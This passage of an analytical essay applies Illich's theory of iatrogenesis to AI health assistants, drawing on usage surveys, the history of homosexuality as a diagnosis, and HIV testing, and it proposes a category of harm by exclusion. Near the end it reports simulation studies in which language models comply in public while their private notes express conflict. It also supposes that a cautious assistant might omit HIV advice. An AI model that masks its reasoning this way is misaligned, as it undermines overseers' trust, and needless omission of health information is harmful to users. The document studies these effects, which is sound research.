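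Researchers could test for social iatrogenesis by checking four claims: that people come to depend on AI health assistants, that assistants displace clinicians, friends and communities, that they create new demand for care, and that they standardise the language people use to describe their bodies. To establish cultural iatrogenesis, researchers would need to show that people who use assistants become less able to live with grief, pain and dying, perhaps because Western biomedicine displaces other accounts of illness.

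### How many people ask

According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health care every day. One in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users, or about 200 million people, ask weekly. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) cites an OpenAI figure of more than 230 million a week, which also covers questions about wellness.

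Several independent surveys have measured use of AI for health in the United States. West Health (2026) and Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, published polls in March and June. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report the most recent survey in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, for the Pew Research Center.

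| Survey | Dates | What counted as use | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and West Health | October–December 2025 | Used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF | February–March 2026 | Used it for this in the past year | 32% |
| KFF | May 2026 | Use it for this at least monthly | 29% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | June 2026 | Ever use a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

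The results are fairly close, given how much the questions differ. In OpenAI's own survey, three in five American adults had used AI tools for their health in the past three months, a much higher figure. Use is also growing quickly; KFF's monthly figure was 17% in June 2024.

The fullest account of what people ask AI about health is Microsoft's *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 500,000 conversations from January 2026. About 40% were requests for general information. Nearly one in five were about particular symptoms or conditions, and one in seven of these concerned someone other than the user, such as a child or an ageing parent. Other users wanted help with the health system, most often to find a nearby doctor or clinic.

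*People are turning to AI chatbots to plug gaps in health information* (Nature, June 2026) describes an assessment of chatbot queries, apparently this one, as highlighting shortfalls in health care. That seems right for some of the queries, but looking for a doctor is not necessarily a sign of a shortfall, since people used phone books to do it when health care worked well.

OpenAI reports a similar sign of unmet need. Seven in ten American health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, which the company defines as 8am to 5pm. That is not far above the 62.5% that would fall outside those hours if conversations were spread evenly around the clock. But people sleep for many of the hours when clinics are closed, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that questions about symptoms and emotional wellbeing made up a larger share of conversations in the evening and at night.

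### Do people come to depend on assistants?

Most people don't ask AI assistants about health often enough to suggest that they depend on them. Healthcare Dive reports that in a Pew survey, 7% of insured Americans and 11% of uninsured Americans said they got health information from AI often or extremely often.

How often people use an AI health assistant is a poor measure of their dependence on it. A person with diabetes may ask about food every day and still be able to manage without the answers. Illich was concerned about radical monopoly, in which people lose the ability to look after themselves.

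*Using an AI chatbot for therapy or health advice* (Santhanam, 2025) reports experts' warnings that chatbots wear away critical thinking. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Santhanam that companies build chatbots to keep users engaged for as long as possible, and called their coding "basically addictive". Several participants in the survey by Hobbs and colleagues also worried about how relying on chatbots would affect their minds. These fears are reasonable, but none of the people quoted had measured a loss of ability.

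In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people who used their usual methods did at least as well as people with a chatbot, so in 2024 the public could still manage without one. To find out whether long-term use changes this, researchers could randomly assign people to use an assistant for every minor ailment for a year, then take it away and compare how well they and a control group cope.

### Do assistants displace clinicians?

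AI health assistants seem to replace some visits but not clinicians in general. In KFF's March poll, 80% of adults had sought health information or advice from a professional in the past year, far more than had asked AI. In the Gallup survey, 59% of recent users had used AI for research before seeing a doctor and 56% after. PBS News concluded from such polls that AI tools have not stopped people from seeking professional care.

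Fox 5 New York's *AI shaping our health care decisions* reports from the Gallup survey that 14% skipped a visit to the doctor's office because of what AI told them. Fox 5 presents this as a share of everyone polled, but it probably covers only people who had used AI for health care information. Gallup gives another figure only for that group, and Fox 5 presents that one as a share of everyone too.

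KFF found that 42% of people who had asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a doctor, and 58% of those who had asked about their mental health did not follow up with a professional. These figures are weaker evidence that AI replaces professional care than they seem, because many of these people would not have seen anyone anyway. About one in five users said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for asking AI, and a similar share said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment.

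Illich wanted people to need doctors less, so he would not have counted every skipped doctor's visit as harm. Someone who correctly decides that a cold will pass has done what he hoped for. If the decision is wrong and an illness gets worse, the harm is clinical, and it becomes social only if the health system changes in response.

Barnhart (2026) argues in *Solidarity or Segregation* that ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT that can draw on a user's medical records, may appear to meet needs that the American health system leaves unmet, and that politicians might then feel less pressure to pay for clinics, staff and insurance. An assistant could cause social iatrogenesis in this way even if all its answers were true. However, Barnhart gives no example of a government or hospital that has cut services for this reason, and counts this among the anticipated risks, not those that researchers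 have established.

### Do they displace friends and communities?

This kind of displacement is closer to what Illich feared, and the best evidence on it comes from Hobbs and colleagues. In August and September 2026 they surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about 15 situations involving mental health, gender and sexual health, and relationships. On average, LGBTQ+ respondents were 8.5 percentage points less likely than the other 13 to have used a chatbot in a given situation. The estimate is rough because the comparison group was so small, and the 95% credible interval runs from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely.

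Respondents who had friends and family to ask often preferred asking them. Others turned to a chatbot because they felt they had nobody else to ask. One had transgender-related questions that thin, non-transgender friends would not understand, and another was still in the closet. Several could not afford a therapist. A lesbian respondent in a rural, religious area had considered asking a chatbot about identifying as non-binary. This respondent expected better information from it than from people nearby, who might be biased.

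Chatbots are less neutral than some of these respondents believed, since Chang and colleagues found that models stereotyped gay patients. They may still be better to consult than the only people nearby.

These answers suggest that chatbots are filling gaps more than replacing friends. Similarly, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 18% of all American adults, or about half of those who use chatbots for health, ask them about things they are uncomfortable talking about. Many of these conversations might never have happened with a person.

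But neither survey can rule out a slower kind of displacement. If a chatbot answers a lonely teenager's questions well enough, he has less reason to look for a local group where he might also make friends. Researchers would have to follow people for years to see this. The respondents were paid survey-takers, about half of them from the United States or Britain, and they described their own use from memory.

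### Correction in public and in private

People in a community forum can read each other's answers and point out mistakes, which cannot happen in a private chat. QueerAF's *In the 'room of one' that AI chats create* (2026), from an LGBTQIA+ news organisation in Britain, makes this argument about questions on transgender people. Readers can complain when a newspaper prints something misleading, but when a chatbot misleads a worried mother, nobody else sees the answer and can tell her it is wrong. *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) raises a related problem for health agencies, which can check a few public notices before release but not millions of individual versions.

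The argument is particularly strong for omissions. If the man in the opening example had posted his question on a forum with varied readers, a gay reader might have suggested that he think about HIV, even if the man hadn't said he was gay or known that anything was missing.

Clinicians sometimes correct false assumptions on forums. They did so for all the Reddit questions that Sambara and colleagues used, but the questions were chosen for that reason. GPT-5 usually challenged the false assumptions in the same questions, so a chatbot can provide some of this correction itself.

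Forums also have drawbacks that the argument leaves out. One respondent to Hobbs and colleagues described the search for affirming material about being a trans man as long and disheartening, and said it could be "even transphobic within the LGBTQ community". A man who is afraid of being recognised may not post at all. A consultation with a doctor is also private, so privacy alone can't make an assistant harmful. The difference is that colleagues and regulators have ways to review a doctor's work.

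Researchers can partly make up for the lack of an audience for AI health answers by asking the questions themselves. QueerAF collected 504 answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to questions that invented users might ask. But some people will have acted on such answers before a test like this reveals a pattern, and the test doesn't reach them.

AI has not replaced social media as a source of health information. In KFF's June poll, 31% of adults used social media for health information at least monthly, about the same share as used AI. Among everyone who used social media for this, however often, 36% said a major reason was to learn from people with the same condition or similar experiences.

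### Do assistants create demand for care?

An assistant creates demand if it leads people to seek care they would not otherwise have wanted. In KFF's March poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later saw a doctor or other provider. But 41% of all AI health users said a major reason for asking was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Many of them were presumably already considering a visit.

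The Gallup results are mixed. Fox 5 New York reports that 22% thought AI had helped them identify a concern sooner, while 19% felt able to skip a medical test. Even the 22% figure is ambiguous, because some of these people may have caught a real disease early, while others may have been like the children in Bergman and Stamm's study, who were disabled by the mistaken belief that they had heart disease.

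One of OpenAI's examples shows an assistant increasing the use of medicine. Rich Kaplan, who has a rare clotting disease, used ChatGPT to compile a review of studies, and the review helped overturn his insurer's refusal to pay for a treatment. But his clinician had already recommended the treatment, so ChatGPT helped him get care he wanted rather than creating a new need.

None of these surveys can measure the net effect, because they rely on people's guesses about what they would have done without AI. Researchers could get a better answer by randomly giving some people access to an assistant and counting visits, tests and prescriptions in both groups' medical records. They would also have to judge which of the extra visits were useful.

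### A standard way to describe the body

If millions of people learn about their symptoms from a few similar models, they may describe them in similar words. A person who used to say that grief sat on her chest might instead report anxiety with chest tightness. Doctors might find the second description easier to use, but it leaves out the grief that she thinks is the problem.

There is some evidence that the models' own language is narrow. In QueerAF's test, 94% of the answers explained trans people through law or medicine, although four in five were fully accurate. The lead researcher, Chloe Turner, said an answer could be accurate in a narrow sense "and yet remain distorted". But the 94% combines law with medicine, and some questions, such as one about a school's toilet rules, were already partly legal. It would help to know how often newspapers, or trans people themselves, explain the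 subject this way.

There is much less evidence about users. Some respondents in Hobbs and colleagues' study found chatbots' advice generic, while a trans man with a question about the effects of testosterone wanted a single overview because online sources disagreed. Neither finding shows that anyone's language changed.

The Copilot study can't show it either, despite its size. To protect privacy, Costa-Gomes and colleagues worked from short English summaries that a language model wrote, and more than half of the conversations were in other languages. The summaries remove the users' own words, which a researcher would need. It would be better to ask people to describe a pain or a low mood in their own words before and after several months of using an assistant, and to compare their descriptions with those of people who had not used one.

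Xu and colleagues found that questions in more medical language received slightly fuller answers, so users may also have an incentive to write more like doctors.

### Grief, pain and dying

None of the studies cited here followed people who used an assistant while they were grieving, in chronic pain or dying. Costa-Gomes and colleagues sorted conversations into 12 categories. None is specifically about these experiences, though some conversations about them probably fall under emotional wellbeing.

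The closest evidence concerns mental health. KFF found that 11% of adults had used AI in the past year for advice or coping skills, and 9% had talked through personal concerns with it, as they might with a companion. DeVerna and colleagues cite a study in which AI-supported techniques for dealing with negative thoughts helped 67% of participants. Most readers would count this as evidence against cultural iatrogenesis, since people seem to be learning to cope. Illich might have seen it as more of the addiction to therapeutic relationships that he complained about.

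To decide between these readings, researchers would need to know what people can do without the assistant. They could randomly assign recently widowed people to one of two versions. The first would recommend a counsellor in every answer, as in the earlier example. The second would also ask about friends, family and mourning customs, and would recommend a counsellor only when there was a reason to. A year later, the researchers could ask participants whom they had talked to, which customs they had kept, and how they would comfort a bereaved friend. If the first group did worse on these measures, that would be evidence that the framing of accurate advice can cause cultural iatrogenesis.

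The claim that assistants spread Western biomedical accounts is also mostly untested. It is plausible because medical websites and journals supply much of what models learn about illness. DeVerna and colleagues report that answers in languages other than English are less accurate and less consistent, but an accurate and consistent answer about death could still ignore everything the reader's family believes. QueerAF's result is about a British political debate. A proper test would put the same questions about pain or mourning to assistants in many languages and ask local people which explanations and practices were missing.

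This gap matters because most of the survey evidence comes from the United States, but only about 22% of the Copilot conversations do. Illich's cultural examples, such as the Chilean ambulance and Aztec massage, came from places where modern medicine was still replacing other practices.

### The opposite reading

Assistants may also do the reverse of what Illich described and return knowledge to lay people. OpenAI writes that Americans use ChatGPT to gain "more agency over their health". The company has an interest in saying so, but independent surveys partly support it. Gallup found that 46% of people who had used AI for health care information felt more confident when they talked to a professional. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of people who used chatbots for health considered the information extremely or very helpful, while 5% found it unhelpful.

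Illich's complaint about Mexican drugstores fits this reading. An assistant that explains what a drug does, what to avoid while taking it and when to stop gives buyers back the information from the missing leaflet and lets them ask questions about it.

Some uses of AI look like the self-care Illich wanted to revive. In the Copilot data, 12.1% of conversations about conditions and care were about treating minor injuries at home, and 11.5% of those about emotional wellbeing were about supporting a child, friend or relative. A gay man in the survey by Hobbs and colleagues, who was struggling with heteronormative ideas of marriage, used Gemini to think about whether he could be happy with a family.

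Most of the evidence for this reading is about confidence, and people can be confident without knowing more. KFF found that 69% of monthly AI users were confident they could tell true health information from false when it came from AI, compared with 51% of people who used it less or never, but KFF did not test whether either group could. Someone who feels more confident with a doctor may also need doctors just as much as before.

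Rossillo's *Paging 'Dr. ChatGPT'* describes a kidney patient who had symptoms of low sodium. She gave ChatGPT a list of her medicines, and it recommended stopping one that could cause low sodium. She did so without asking her doctor, and her sodium had stabilised by her next visit. The doctor worried about what would have happened if ChatGPT had been wrong. Illich might have been pleased that she acted for herself, but he would also have asked whether she could now recognise the problem on her own or would need to ask ChatGPT again.

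## Can a theory of too much medicine describe people who get too little?

One objection is that Illich thought people got too much medicine, but the man who did not test for HIV got too little. If Illich was right about medicine in general, an assistant that keeps someone away from it might even help that person. On this view, the central case is close to the reverse of iatrogenesis, and a typology meant for drug reactions and needless operations does not suit it.

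Illich's own text gives the objection considerable support. In the *Medical Nemesis* chapter on political remedies, he wrote that in rich countries, more access for people who now receive less "would only equalize the delivery of professional illusions and torts". Navarro quotes the first edition as claiming, more bluntly, that less access to the existing health system would "benefit the poor".

Illich especially criticized testing people who feel well. He cited two dozen controlled studies in which check-ups and early diagnosis did not increase life expectancy. He wrote that the serious diseases only such screening can find are often incurable, and that early treatment just makes the patient worse. In any case, he argued, the tests turn healthy people into patients "anxious for their verdict". A man with no symptoms who orders an HIV test fits this description well.

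Illich noticed people who miss out on care, but he ranked their loss below other kinds of damage. The New York Review of Books quotes a passage from the first edition about a cancer hospital in São Paulo that might deprive dozens of villages of a small clinic. Illich did not consider this the most important problem, because it "does not undermine the ability of people to care for themselves". The reviewer called inequality "a false trail" in the book, because Illich's main argument implies that the rich are paying for something that harms them.

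Clinical iatrogenesis can include people who get too little medicine, because Illich defined it by what made someone ill and set no minimum amount of medicine. But he wrote the definition to argue for less medicine, which would not have helped this man. The man's case therefore fits the definition, but that does not show that the theory behind it is useful for understanding his case.

### Critics on need and access

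Navarro came closest to making this objection at the time. In a note to his 1975 critique, he wrote that Illich's focus on addiction to medical care seemed to ignore a valid need for it. He also thought Illich was wrong to judge medicine by whether it cured disease and prevented death, because most illness in rich countries is chronic, and good care can reduce disability and discomfort without curing anyone. HIV is now a chronic illness. Treatment does not remove the virus, but people who start it early and keep taking it can expect to live about as long as anyone else.

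Navarro argued more broadly that doctors administer the health system but a corporate and upper-middle class controls it, while about 80% of Americans have no say over what it produces or what they receive. In his view, telling people to look after themselves leaves this arrangement in place and treats the sick as the cause of their own illness. He gave the example of campaigns to change what individuals eat, which don't address what food companies choose to make and sell. Telling the man who did not test that he should have asked the chatbot a better question would blame him in the same way.

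Illich had a reasonable answer to part of this. *The Right to Useful Unemployment and Its Professional Enemies* separates the gap between rich and poor from a newer kind of poverty, in which people become unable to do things for themselves. Illich accepted that the usual terms of class struggle "appropriately reveal and reduce" the gap. He could therefore accept much of what Navarro wrote about access and still insist that redistribution would not restore people's ability to do things for themselves. Class also can't explain the central case by itself, because a rich gay man who asked the same question would get the same answer.

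The sociologist Paul Starr worried about how governments might use ideas like Illich's. In his 1976 essay *The Politics of Therapeutic Nihilism*, he criticised the return of therapeutic nihilism, the belief that medical treatment mostly does not work. The political danger is that general doubt about medicine becomes a reason to spend less on people who have only recently gained access to it. Starr was not an apologist for doctors either. In his later history of American medicine, he examined how they came to monopolise their market and set their own standards with public approval, according to The New York Review of Books.

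Illich wanted to limit how much care any one person could claim, not to cut care only for the poor, so the largest cuts would fall on those who received most. He also wrote that such limits were probably unachievable in a democracy without equal access. But a government can adopt his doubts about medicine without the limit, and then the people with the least care lose some of it.

Doctors replied too. David Horrobin, a medical researcher, wrote a book in response, *Medical Hubris*, titled after Illich's word for medicine's presumption. Philip Rhodes, a doctor in Adelaide, published a shorter reply in the *British Medical Journal* in December 1974, which The New York Review of Books quotes at length. Rhodes argued that large populations need both expensive technological medicine and the simple kind Illich preferred, and that doctors must largely decide the mixture because amateurs do not understand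 what medicine can achieve.

The reviewer pointed out that many of Illich's facts came from doctors. Rhodes's position has a further difficulty when people get too little care, because doctors are sometimes the reason. In the Seattle study of lesbians and cervical screening, physicians had told eight women that they did not need the test.

The reviewer's own objection is harder to answer. Illich played down cures for tuberculosis because deaths from it had been falling since the nineteenth century, well before the drugs arrived. This may be true of the population, but it does not help someone who has tuberculosis now and whom medicine can cure. Reason's *Political Nemesis*, a review of the 1976 edition, summarised Illich as claiming that medicine does more harm than good overall, and rejected that claim. Even if the claim were correct, it would not show whether a particular person is better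 off without a particular test.

Later readers have mostly kept Illich's questions and dropped some of his medical claims. In *Medical Nemesis 40 years on*, O'Mahony (2016) asked whether events since Illich's book was published had strengthened his thesis. For the book's fiftieth anniversary, Evans credited Illich with anticipating evidence-based medicine, but called some of his criticisms "frankly dangerous", including his dismissal of most treatment for cancer, heart disease and high blood pressure. Evans, who had spent a career looking after patients with intractable pain, also found it hard to accept Illich's view that medicine had deprived them of an art of suffering.

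The sociologist Robert Dingwall writes in Social Science Space that scientific medicine is generally accepted to have helped raise life expectancy since 1950, though by much less than the gains of the previous century. He still thinks Illich was right to ask how far one narrow vision of health should govern people's lives. For example, health officials now ask how to overcome people's reluctance to be vaccinated, but rarely whether they should try. Both retrospectives support Illich's views on who should make decisions about health more than his views on which medicine works, and the man who did not test needed medicine that works.

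### Homosexuality as a diagnosis

Gay men have long experienced doctors' power to decide who is ill. Illich did not name homosexuality in the main text of his chapter on the medicalisation of life, but it would have been one of his best examples.

For much of Western history, religions decided what sex between men meant. According to *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015), authority shifted towards law and medicine in the nineteenth century, and what had been treated as the sin of sodomy came to be treated as a medical condition, homosexuality. *Medicine, Medicalization, and the Medical Model* adds that Victorian medical writers were the first to describe "the homosexual" as a separate type of person, with a distinctive anatomy and psychology. In 1952, the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance" in the first edition of its list of mental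 disorders, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM). The 1968 edition reclassified it as a "sexual deviation".

The evidence for diagnosing homosexuality as a mental disorder came largely from patients who had sought treatment, and some of it from prisoners. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the test results of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, and found no more disturbance among the gay men. Drescher writes that American psychiatrists mostly ignored such research.

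Some of the damage was clinical in Illich's sense. Literary Hub's *Death of a Diagnosis* reports that as late as the 1940s some psychoanalysts approved lobotomies (operations that cut connections in the brain) as a cure for homosexuality. Other damage was social. The diagnosis also harmed men who had never seen a psychiatrist, because it helped justify the laws that made homosexuality a crime in 42 states.

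Illich wrote that people in a "morbid society" prefer a diagnosis to any other negative label, including that of criminal. Drescher similarly describes how some gay organisations of the mid-twentieth century accepted that homosexuality was an illness because the alternative was to be condemned as immoral. These organisations were willing to work with professionals who tried to cure it.

Other activists thought the diagnosis was a major source of the stigma. They disrupted the association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971, and then won places on its panels. In 1972 the psychiatrist John Fryer spoke there in disguise, as "Dr. H Anonymous", about the discrimination that gay psychiatrists faced from their colleagues. Meanwhile a subcommittee under Robert Spitzer asked what mental disorders have in common. It concluded that nearly all of them regularly cause distress or impair a person's ability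 to function socially, and that homosexuality does not.

On 15 December 1973 the association's trustees voted to remove the diagnosis, with one abstention and no votes against (Lewis, 2016, *We Are Certain of Our Own Insanity*). The activist Frank Kameny joked that millions of people had gone to bed mentally ill and woken up cured (History Workshop, *In the Shadow of Diagnosis*). Psychoanalysts who opposed the decision forced a referendum, but 58% of the 10,000 members who voted upheld the removal.

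This supports Illich's account of labelling and his view that only political action can undo social iatrogenesis. Hectors (2023), in *Homosexuality in the DSM*, stresses how unusual the outcome was, since the medical profession rarely gives up control over an area of human behaviour. Even then, the profession kept some control through a new diagnosis, sexual orientation disturbance, for people distressed by their attraction to their own sex. This diagnosis kept therapies to change sexual orientation legitimate, and its successor stayed in the manual until 1987.

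The vote removed something harmful, which suggests that gay men needed less medicine. But it did not improve anyone's care, and gay men soon needed a great deal of care.

### Activists who demanded more medicine

American doctors reported the first cases of what we now call AIDS in June 1981, seven and a half years after the vote. Illich's suspicion of testing people who feel well would have been sensible for a time. When laboratories began using a blood test for HIV antibodies in 1985, doctors had no effective treatment. A man who tested positive could lose his job or his insurance, and some gay organisations advised against taking the test.

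Once drugs began to appear, activists demanded them. In March 1987 a group in New York founded ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power. It protested against the price of AZT, the first approved HIV drug, at about $10,000 a year, and against the slow testing and approval of others. In October 1988 more than 1,000 demonstrators surrounded the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration, which licenses drugs in the United States. They wanted more treatment, and thought they were being left to die because it was coming too slowly.

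Someone defending Illich could point to AZT. In the Concorde trial, 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms were randomly assigned to start the drug at once or wait until their health declined. After three years, 92% of the first group and 94% of the second were alive, so early treatment had brought side effects and no gain in survival. But combinations of newer drugs came into use in 1996, and the American death rate from HIV fell by 47% from 1996 to 1997. After that, people who did not know they had HIV were missing treatment that could save their lives.

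In 1985, the HIV test was therefore closer to the kind of medicine Illich attacked than it was in 1997, though the test had changed much less than the treatment. Whether someone gets too much or too little medicine depends on what can be done afterwards, so the answer can become outdated as treatment changes.

The activists also did things that Illich might have admired. They ran buyers' clubs that imported unapproved drugs. They taught themselves enough virology and statistics to argue with researchers about trial design, and they won seats on the committees that planned trials. Illich generally expected people to become less capable as they used more medicine. The activists wanted more medicine and less professional control over it, and to some extent they got both.

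The two episodes show that the same people can get too much of one kind of medicine and too little of another. Psychiatrists treated gay men for an illness they did not have, and a decade later the health system was slow to treat AIDS, which was killing them. An AI health assistant could make both mistakes with one user. It might suggest a mental health assessment when a gay man asks about migraines and mentions his boyfriend, but say nothing about HIV when he asks about condoms without mentioning his boyfriend. A theory of too much medicine covers only the first mistake, which is a reason to try extending the theory before discarding it.

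### Cheap tools in ordinary hands

The best defence of the typology is what Illich conceded. In the first chapter of *Medical Nemesis*, he accepted that doctors can cure syphilis "quickly and easily", often with one injection. He thought the useful procedures for common diseases were usually very cheap and needed little skill, unless professionals monopolised them. He praised condoms, soap and vaccination needles, but refused to call them medical equipment because they did the most good once they became part of ordinary life.

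China in the late 1960s seemed to Illich to have proved the point on a large scale. Millions of ordinary people there had learned within months to use almost every health device that demonstrably worked. In the first edition, he gave the pregnancy test as an example of advanced technology packaged for people to use by themselves.

An HIV self-test is the same sort of object. It is cheap, a person can use it at home, and some versions give a result in about 20 minutes. It also avoids much of what Illich disliked about screening, because no professional summons the man or assigns him the role of patient, and at first nobody else knows the result. Illich could therefore have counted the loss of a self-test as a loss of self-care. He would still have wanted the man to have clear instructions. In American studies of the first home test, about one in 12 people with HIV got a negative result, and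 a test can also miss an infection from the past three months.

Another passage bears even more directly on the objection because it describes people who died from too little treatment. Discussing hospitals in *Medical Nemesis*, Illich wrote that many children in poor countries had died of cholera or diarrhoea because nobody gave them a simple solution to drink in time. Care there had centred on intravenous drips at a distant hospital. The children received no medicine, yet Illich blamed the way medicine was organised. The passage is in the part of the book on social iatrogenesis, so his theory allowed for harm by deprivation from the start.

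These concessions have limits. Illich's endorsement of the cervical smear depended on women having it four times a year, which is 20 times as often as the English programme now invites them. His evidence was that early treatment improved five-year survival, but that figure can rise even when nobody lives longer. Suppose a woman will die of cancer at 60 whatever doctors do. If they find it at 57, she survives for three years. If a test finds it at 53, she counts as a five-year survivor, though she still dies at 60. Navarro noted at the time that Illich was more optimistic about early surgery for cervical cancer than most researchers. Screening does work, because it lets doctors remove abnormal cells before they become cancer, but Illich's reason for believing in it was weak.

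HIV treatment is a bigger problem for this defence. Treating syphilis often takes one injection, while treating HIV takes lifelong drugs, laboratories and companies to develop them, and clinics to monitor the patient. The test is valuable mainly because all this exists. The New York Review of Books doubted that medicine could advance without expensive research beyond the simple, egalitarian kind Illich wanted, and the HIV drugs support that doubt. Illich's concessions support giving the man a test, but they don't explain why the man should then want what modern medicine offers.

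### Adding harm by exclusion

Illich's typology can therefore cover missing care, but it does not explain why this man missed the test when other men would not have. In the cholera example, the drips at the hospital drew attention away from a simple remedy, so an excess in one place caused a lack in another. Nothing similar happened in this man's case. The assistant had the information and would probably have given it to a user it recognised as gay.

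Illich's classification needs an addition, which we can call harm by exclusion. It occurs when a service meets a need for some people but not for others with the same need, because it does not recognise them as its intended users. Illich compared how a patient fared with treatment to how he would have fared without it. To find exclusion, we also have to compare him with someone who has the same need and whom the service recognises.

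The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose that 40% of gay men would have an HIV test without the assistant. With it, 70% of those whose answers mention HIV have a test, compared with 50% of those whose answers assume a female partner. (These numbers are invented, and the two groups are otherwise alike.) The second group's testing rate is ten percentage points higher than it would be without the assistant, so there is no iatrogenesis on average. But it is 20 points lower than it would have been with the answer the other men got. The table shows how the comparisons combine for individual users.

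| | Worse off than without the assistant | No worse off than without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Served worse than others with the same need** | A gay man who would otherwise have phoned a clinic | A gay man who would otherwise have asked nobody |
| **Served as well as others with the same need** | A patient who stops a drug he needs after an answer that would alarm anyone | A user who gets good advice |

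One could object that this turns every imperfect benefit into a harm. A free clinic that treats 100 people has not injured the next person in the queue. The objection is good when help is scarce, and it is a reason not to call the man who would otherwise have asked nobody a victim of iatrogenesis. It is weaker here because a sentence about HIV testing takes nothing from other users, and the assistant already gives it to some of them. Whether or not his loss is fully a harm, a developer who looked only for people left worse off than before would miss it.

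A coder would do better to record exclusion separately for every case, including those in which the assistant left nobody worse off. It should not become a fourth category alongside Illich's three, because those describe how a harm reaches people and exclusion describes whom a service fails to reach. Exclusion can happen in one conversation or through the organisation of a whole health system, as it did for the children with cholera.

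## Which parts of the concept fail when the source of harm is software?

Illich defined clinical iatrogenesis as harm caused by remedies, physicians or hospitals. An AI health assistant is none of these, unless its advice counts as a remedy. Several writers have extended iatrogenesis to technology, and each changed part of the concept to make it fit.

### Earlier extensions to technology

The oldest extension is "e-iatrogenesis", which Jonathan Weiner and colleagues proposed in 2007. Ash, Kilo and colleagues quote its definition in *Roadmap for Provision of Safer Healthcare Information Systems* as patient harm "caused at least in part by the application of health information ...". They applied it to hospital record systems, software that prompts doctors' decisions, and programs through which doctors order drugs and tests. With all of these, a professional may catch the software's mistake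 before it affects the patient.

Ash and colleagues found seven studies, which attributed less than 1% of all errors to such systems. But all seven used databases of reported errors, which would miss harm that occurs when a system works as designed.

The definition of e-iatrogenesis requires harm but not an error. *Reducing unnecessary testing in a CPOE system* describes doctors who ordered too many of one blood test through a hospital's computer system. The researchers declined to call this e-iatrogenesis because they had no evidence that the extra tests harmed anyone. The man who did not test for HIV was harmed without any error, so his case fits the definition if an AI assistant counts as health information technology.

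Vogt, Hofmann and Getz (2016), in *The new holism*, applied Illich's social and cultural categories to the care of healthy people. They analysed 40 publications on "P4" medicine, which is meant to be predictive, preventive, personalised and participatory. It relies on measuring people continuously, from their genes to their daily habits. In one early project, almost all of the 100 participants thought they were mostly well, but the researchers found several things to act on in every participant.

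Vogt and colleagues feared that this kind of medicine would describe personal and social problems in biological terms and displace other ways of dealing with them. This could happen even if every measurement were correct, so their argument comes closer than the other extensions to describing harm from accurate advice. But they were criticising a plan and had no data on harm. They also discussed social and cultural iatrogenesis together, without saying which harms belonged to each.

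De Kok's *Iatrogenic to AI-trogenic Harm*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, proposes the word "AI-trogenic" on the grounds that iatrogenic harm usually traces back to one clinical act by one accountable person. Its main example is an American algorithm that used biased spending data to predict which patients would benefit from preventive care. The algorithm overlooked more than half of the Black patients with complex conditions, and responsibility was spread across the data, the design and the institutions involved.

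This contrast works for the everyday medical use of "iatrogenic" but not for Illich's, because he defined social iatrogenesis as harm that can occur without an encounter with a doctor. In reply to a reader's comment, de Kok acknowledges that Illich had stretched the term to systemic problems. A single new word for all harm from medical AI would also be less useful for sorting cases than Illich's three terms.

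In *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) kept Illich's three adjectives, clinical, social and cultural, but treated iatrogenic harm as part of sociotechnical harm, a broader category that includes harm from AI systems that work as intended. They asked 20 people in the UK about medical AI, 17 of whom belonged to at least one minority or marginalised group. All 20 were worried about some kind of sociotechnical harm. The researchers used the example of a robot that assesses emergency patients and whose findings a clinician must approve. They did not sort the participants' worries into Illich's categories.

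In two papers from March 2026, both with the main title *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, the psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui treats AI alignment itself as the harmful treatment. Alignment means the training and instructions that are supposed to make a model safe. The more theoretical paper draws on 262 simulations in which language models talked to one another, and gives each of Illich's levels an observable sign:

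- Clinical: a hidden content filter disturbs the group, and the disturbed messages then trigger the filter more often.
- Social: the models analyse a wrong in their private notes but do nothing about it.
- Cultural: under heavier safety instructions, the models comply in public while their private notes express more conflict.

The other paper reports 1,584 simulations in 16 languages. It uses "clinical iatrogenesis" to mean harm caused by a corrective instruction itself. Fukui told some models to think as individuals, to reduce conformity, and those models became the main source of the group's problems. The paper calls the third level "structural", as Illich did in his first edition.

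In both papers, the harmed party is a group of models, and the harm is a score calculated from what they write. Nobody asks for health advice, so the results can't show that assistants harm their users. They do suggest checking whether an assistant leaves out sex between men when its developer tells it to be cautious about sex. If it does, that safety measure could lead a user to miss an HIV test.

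### A healer with a duty of care

Doctors owe their patients a duty of care. Developers often state in their terms of use that an assistant does not give medical advice, partly to avoid taking on such a duty. If iatrogenesis required a duty of care, the man's case might not count.

Illich's definition doesn't require the source of harm to have duties, because it includes remedies such as drugs, which have none. According to *Iatrogenesis in the Context of Residential Dementia Care*, the word first appeared in the medical literature in a 1924 psychiatry textbook by Eugen Bleuler, and referred to patients who reacted badly to a physician's diagnosis. Doctors turned their attention to harm from drugs only after the Second World War, when many patients had bad reactions to penicillin. Harm from an assistant that can only talk is therefore quite close to the original meaning, although Bleuler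 was thinking of patients upset by a doctor's words, and the man in the example was wrongly reassured.

A duty matters more when the harm comes from an omission. We can say that a doctor should have asked a man about his partners, but we would not say this of a magazine article about condoms. An AI assistant is between the two, because it answers one person's question but has no agreed obligation to find out more about that person.

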